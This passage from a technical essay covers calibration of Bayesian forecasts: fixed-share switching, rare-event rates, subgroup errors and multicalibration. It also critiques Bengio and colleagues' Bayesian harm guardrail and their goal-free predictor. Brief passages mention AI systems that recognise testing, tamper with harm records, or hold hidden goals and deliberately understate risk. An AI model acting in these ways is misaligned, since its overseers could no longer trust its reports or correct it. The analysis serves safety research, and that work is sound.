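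Fixed share is itself a Bayesian mixture, whose members are all the possible sequences of candidates. A sequence that starts with one of K candidates has an initial weight of 1/K. Each switch multiplies its weight by s/K, and each round without a switch multiplies it by at least 1 − s. The usual ln(1/w) argument then bounds the regret against any sequence with c switches in T rounds. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) finds that the bound is lowest when s equals the actual frequency of switches, which gives a regret of at most

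(c + 1) ln K + c ln(T/c) + c nats.

The bound is 12.3 nats for the jump after 10,000 posts in a run of 20,000. The ordinary mixture loses about 540 nats before it recovers. Setting s ten times too high raises the bound only to 19 nats.

Each extra switch adds about ln K + ln(T/c) + 1 nats of loss, which is 11 nats with K = 10 candidates and c = 5 switches in T = 10,000 posts. A forecaster who says 20% when the rate is 35% takes about 180 posts to lose 11 nats, so following a change of this size is worthwhile only if the change lasts longer than that.

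The candidates can be methods as well as fixed rates, so a team could include the frozen model's original scores, an online Platt correction and frequencies from windows of several lengths. The regret bound then applies to the best sequence of these methods, including one that returns to the original scores when a temporary shift ends.

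## Rare events and subgroups

A limit on total error does little to prevent large relative errors about rare events. A model can also be well calibrated over a whole population but poorly calibrated in parts of it. Both problems matter for AI safety because some researchers want to use Bayesian forecasts to block actions that have a small chance of causing serious harm.

### Rare events

Suppose a moderation team wants to know whether credible threats of violence make up less than 1 in 10,000 posts. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the probability of finding no threats among n randomly chosen posts would be (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about n = 30,000. The team therefore has to label about 30,000 posts and find no threats before it can say, with 95% confidence, that threats are rarer than 1 in 10,000. For other small rates, the number of posts required is about 3 divided by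 the rate.

A platform that meets the standard can still fail this check. If the true rate is 1 in 30,000, there is a 63% chance that 30,000 posts include at least one threat. If exactly one turns up, the team needs about 47,000 posts in total to reach the same conclusion. Estimating a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within 20% takes even more data, about a million posts, because the team needs about 100 threats.

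Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* raises a similar concern about safety tests of AI systems. A system that passes may still be dangerous, because conditions in deployment can differ from those in the test and the system might recognise that it is being tested.

The ln(1/w) bound on a mixture's total error is also weak for rare events. If the true probability of a threat is 1 in 10,000 and the forecast is 1 in 100,000, the KL divergence is only 0.00014 nats. With a prior weight of one in a million, the bound is 13.8 nats, which allows about 98,000 such forecasts. Over that many posts, about ten threats would occur, while the forecasts imply about one.

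A simple mixture comes close to this limit. Suppose it assigns a prior weight of one in a million to the true rate, 1 in 10,000, and the remaining weight to a rate of 1 in 100,000. Each threat adds 2.3 nats of evidence for the higher rate, and each harmless post subtracts 0.00009. The average log odds reach zero only after about 98,000 posts, and for most of that time the forecast stays near 1 in 100,000.

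These errors can lead to harmful decisions. If missing a threat does as much harm as 50,000 unnecessary reviews, reviewers should check any post with more than a 1 in 50,000 chance of containing a threat. A team that trusts the forecast of 1 in 100,000 checks none of the 98,000 posts and misses about ten threats. Missing them does as much harm as 490,000 unnecessary reviews, while checking every post would have taken only 98,000 reviews.

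Common calibration measures would hardly detect the problem, because the forecasts are off by only 0.009 percentage points. Understating the risk is the dangerous error, yet log loss penalises it less. Overstating the risk tenfold adds nearly five times as much expected loss as understating it tenfold.

### Errors that cancel between groups

The disease predictor described at the start was calibrated overall because a small overestimate for most patients offset a large underestimate for a few. Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, found the same kind of cancellation in a language model answering exam questions. Its expected calibration error was only 0.02 on five subjects combined, but the error was higher on each subject separately, and 250% higher on virology.

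Some of that difference may be due to chance, since chance alone typically produces an error of about 0.1 with 100 questions in ten bins. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the exam data are limited but report the same pattern on a larger dataset of sentence pairs, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other.

Their remedy needs no labels from the group, which they call a slice. A second, smaller language model reads 20 unlabelled questions from the slice and predicts how reliable the main model's answers will be at each level of confidence. To train this recalibrator, they built 20,000 artificial slices by mixing subjects in different proportions, such as 80% biology and 20% history. They had labels for these questions, so they could calculate the main model's true accuracy on each slice. Training penalised overestimates of accuracy five times as heavily as underestimates.

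The table shows the average calibration error on 2,000 new slices. The two main models, LLaMA-65B and PaLM 2 Large, date from 2023.

| Correction | LLaMA, exam questions | PaLM 2, exam questions | PaLM 2, sentence pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.109 | 0.063 | 0.059 |
| One temperature for all slices | 0.099 | 0.063 | 0.057 |
| Temperature from 20 labelled examples of the slice | 0.120 | 0.079 | 0.094 |
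| Recalibrator with 20 unlabelled examples | 0.074 | 0.053 | 0.045 |

Twenty labels were too few to fit even a single temperature reliably. Twenty unlabelled questions were more useful because the recalibrator had already been trained on thousands of labelled slices and only had to identify which kind of slice the questions came from.

Li and colleagues also used the recalibrator to choose a confidence level above which at least 90% of PaLM 2's exam answers were right. The chosen level met that target on 85% of slices with 20 unlabelled questions and 81% of slices with five, while a level chosen from a curve estimated on 20 labelled questions met it on 47%. The recalibrator did about as well on sentence pairs from domains left out of training as on pairs from familiar domains. But it works only on multiple-choice questions and, like the other methods for unlabelled data, cannot detect a change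 in which answers count as correct.

### Calibration in many overlapping groups

Multicalibration requires a predictor to be calibrated in every group on a chosen list, including groups that overlap, such as patients grouped by age, sex and medical history. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that the number of labelled examples needed to bring the error down to ε in every group grows as 1/ε³, apart from logarithmic factors, compared with 1/ε² for calibration over the whole population.

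Overall calibration takes fewer examples than multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group, because a predictor can achieve overall calibration by always predicting the base rate. The proof uses an event whose probability rises in about 1/ε small steps along a single input, and a short list of groups chosen so that any multicalibrated predictor must recover nearly all the steps, which a constant prediction cannot do. Estimating the probability at each step to within ε takes about 1/ε² examples, so all the steps together take roughly 1/ε³.

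The best method's data requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles that factor. With just a few groups, it may take less data to divide the population into cells by group membership and simply estimate the event rate in each. Three overlapping groups create at most eight cells, but the number can double with each added group, so 20 groups could create about a million. Using only the cell rates would also discard the rest of the model's information about each case.

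*Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) extends the analysis to quantities defined in levels, each depending on the one before. Variance, for example, is defined relative to the mean. The next table omits constants and logarithms, so only the ratios are meaningful.

| Requirement | Growth | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calibration overall | 1/ε² | 400 | 10,000 |
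| Multicalibrated probabilities | 1/ε³ | 8,000 | 1 million |
| Two-level quantities | 1/ε⁴ | 160,000 | 100 million |
| Three-level quantities | 1/ε⁵ | 3.2 million | 10 billion |

According to *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022), the known data requirements for full multicalibration grow exponentially with the number of answers a predictor can choose from, while those for a weaker version grow only polynomially.

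Even multicalibration gives little protection to very small groups, because the definition behind these rates weights each group's error by its share of the population. If a group makes up 1% of patients and its forecasts are off by 50 percentage points, its weighted error is only 0.005. To guarantee an error of at most five points within that group, ε would have to be 0.0005, which makes 1/ε³ eight billion. Sampling the group directly takes far less data, a few hundred labelled cases, but is only possible if someone has already identified the group.

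### A bound on the probability of harm

AI safety researchers have also taken an interest in the convergence theorems. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm from each action an AI system might take, and rejects the action if the estimate is too high. The guardrail has a class of candidate distributions, called theories, and updates their weights by Bayes' rule.

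The mixture's estimate could be too low. Suppose one candidate has a weight of 0.9 and gives an action a 1% chance of harm, while another has a weight of 0.1 and gives it 50%. The mixture's estimate is 5.9%, far below the true risk of 50% if the second candidate is right. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for a candidate that is both cautious and plausible.

For independent observations from a fixed distribution, the guardrail multiplies each candidate's weight by its probability of harm and uses the estimate of the candidate with the largest product. In the example, the products are 0.009 and 0.05, so the guardrail uses 50%. After some finite number of observations, this estimate provably stays at or above the true probability of harm. The proof requires a finite or countable class of candidates that gives the true distribution a positive prior weight.

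The theorem does not give the number of observations that takes. If early data by chance pushed the second candidate's weight down to 0.01, the guardrail would switch to the estimate of 1%, even if 50% were correct. Recovering from such a mistake may also take a lot of data when the candidates differ only on a rare event. If they put the event's rate at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, moving from even odds to 99 to 1 takes about 33,000 observations on average.

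### The bound for dependent data

An AI agent's observations depend on its earlier actions, so Bengio and colleagues prove another bound that allows for dependence and changing conditions. It relies on the fact that if the true candidate starts with prior weight w, then with probability at least 1 − δ its weight never drops below δw. This holds because the reciprocal of the weight starts at 1/w and does not increase on average from one observation to the next. Its chance of ever reaching 1/(δw) is therefore at most δ, by an extension of Markov's inequality to whole sequences.

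The guardrail can use this as follows:

1. Rank the candidates by their current weights.
2. Keep each candidate whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it.
3. Use the highest probability of harm among the candidates kept.

If α is below δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ this estimate is never below the true probability of harm, for any action at any time. The bound holds from the first observation, so the guardrail doesn't need data to be safe, but it needs data to become useful by removing candidates that wrongly predict harm.

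That can take a great deal of data. With a prior weight of one in a million and 95% confidence, α has to be below 0.00000005. Even when the leading candidate has half the total weight, as many as 14 million candidates could remain, and any one of them can block an action. Lattimore and colleagues' method for certifying forecasts had a similar weakness. The data will never remove a candidate that wrongly predicts harm if it agrees with the true one about everything observed so far.

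Keeping such candidates is sometimes right. Suppose one candidate predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the system records harm. Their predictions match until someone tampers with the records. Bengio and colleagues note that a small enough α keeps both candidates. The guardrail could then block the first act of tampering, provided the true candidate classifies tampering as harm.

### The exploding bandit

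To test the guardrails, Bengio and colleagues simulated an agent that chooses among ten actions for up to 25 rounds. A hidden string of ten bits determines each action's average reward, and each reward includes random noise. If a reward exceeds a set level, the game "explodes" and ends. The agent prefers high rewards, so its goal conflicts with safety. All 1,024 possible strings start with equal weight, so the true one is always among the candidates.

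With α close to 0, the guardrail for dependent data rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. For values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the mixture's average estimate. The guarantee at 95% confidence requires α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005.

The estimates were at or above the true probability of harm more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a true probability of 50%, large values of α usually produced an underestimate. The good overall record came from less dangerous actions, where underestimates matter less.

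Limiting the risk of each action also does little to limit the total risk. Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions when it accepted any action with up to a 10% risk, since 25 actions with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of causing at least one. To keep the total risk over a million equally risky actions below 5%, each would need a risk of about 1 in 20 million. Estimating probabilities that small takes a lot of data because the events are so rare.

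### Objections to the harm bound

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the paper, accepts the mathematics but objects to the assumption that the true distribution is in the class. Checking this assumption for a system that acts in the open world means checking that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is the safety problem the bound was supposed to solve. The note also argues that no guarantee holds if the assumption is false.

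For independent data, Bengio and colleagues have a partial answer, because the weights concentrate on the candidates closest to the truth in KL divergence. But a candidate can be close by this measure and still badly understate the risk of a rare harm. One that puts a 1 in 10,000 risk at 1 in 100,000 is only 0.00014 nats from the truth, so it could easily be the closest one available.

Bengio assumes "a sufficiently broad prior", which makes it more likely that the class of candidates contains the truth. A broader prior raises the ceiling on total error only a little, but it can make the system much more cautious. Making a class of equally weighted candidates a thousand times larger makes α a thousand times smaller, so far less plausible candidates can block an action. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems, and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless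 behaviour could help.

Another objection is that nobody knows how to build the predictor the theorems assume. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, one of the paper's co-authors agrees that obtaining it is probably the hard part. The co-author describes the aim as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety.

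### A predictor without goals

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) continue the search for such a predictor in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. LawZero, a nonprofit for safe AI design, explains the motive in its announcement of the work, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026): systems trained to imitate people and optimise for outcomes may develop goals that their designers never intended. A predictor with hidden goals could deliberately understate the risk of actions that serve those goals.

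The proposed predictor would estimate the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed dataset. The dataset separates established facts from records that someone made a claim, so that the predictor learns to explain what people say instead of imitating it. Training rewards predictions only for matching the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives based on the dataset, and never for their effects on the world. A guardrail then withholds any answer whose release would raise the estimated risk of harm too much.

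The main theorem concerns the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that raises the risk of harm above a chosen limit even with the guardrail in place:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised networks with about the same training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this fraction. Nobody has measured R or C, but if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

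Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 users over 100 conversation turns each, and the guardrail has to miss the danger on all 10,000 turns. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The theorem does not assume that errors are independent, and real errors might share a cause. A single bias that makes a network understate every rare risk tenfold would produce all 10,000 errors, and log loss would barely penalise it. The paper acknowledges that its argument for a small R can fail if harmful errors line up with common variations among networks of similar loss. The paper requires training to include enough questions about safety, which would make such a bias more visible. Researchers could also test the claim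 that R is small by searching for dangerous predictors among networks with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim, but a search that found none would not prove it.

Another objection is that a network might contain information that it does not express in its answers. According to the paper, the network has to justify its estimates with explicit statements that people can inspect, though this solves only part of the problem. Many individually acceptable answers could also add up to a large risk, as in the bandit experiment. The argument therefore needs a separate assumption that the guardrail would keep total risk within the limit if the predictor matched the posterior exactly.

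### Honest mistakes

The theorem uses the Bayesian posterior, rather than the true probabilities, to assess danger. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude harm caused by honest, uncoordinated mistakes that result from a lack of data or computing power. They also say the theorems do not settle the separate question of whether the dataset contains enough information to recognise a hazard.

After 50,000 posts, the posterior of the mixture that understated the rate of threats typically still puts that rate near 1 in 100,000, when the true rate is 1 in 10,000. A predictor that reproduced this posterior perfectly would be honest in the paper's sense, but a guardrail that relied on the predictor would still let most of the threats through.

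In response to the objection that real data are finite, the paper says its accuracy claims hold only in the limit of enough data and computation. Short of that limit, it recommends safety margins and withholding answers when uncertainty is large. But those margins allow for the gap between the network and the posterior. More computation can close that gap, while correcting the posterior itself takes more evidence about the hazard.
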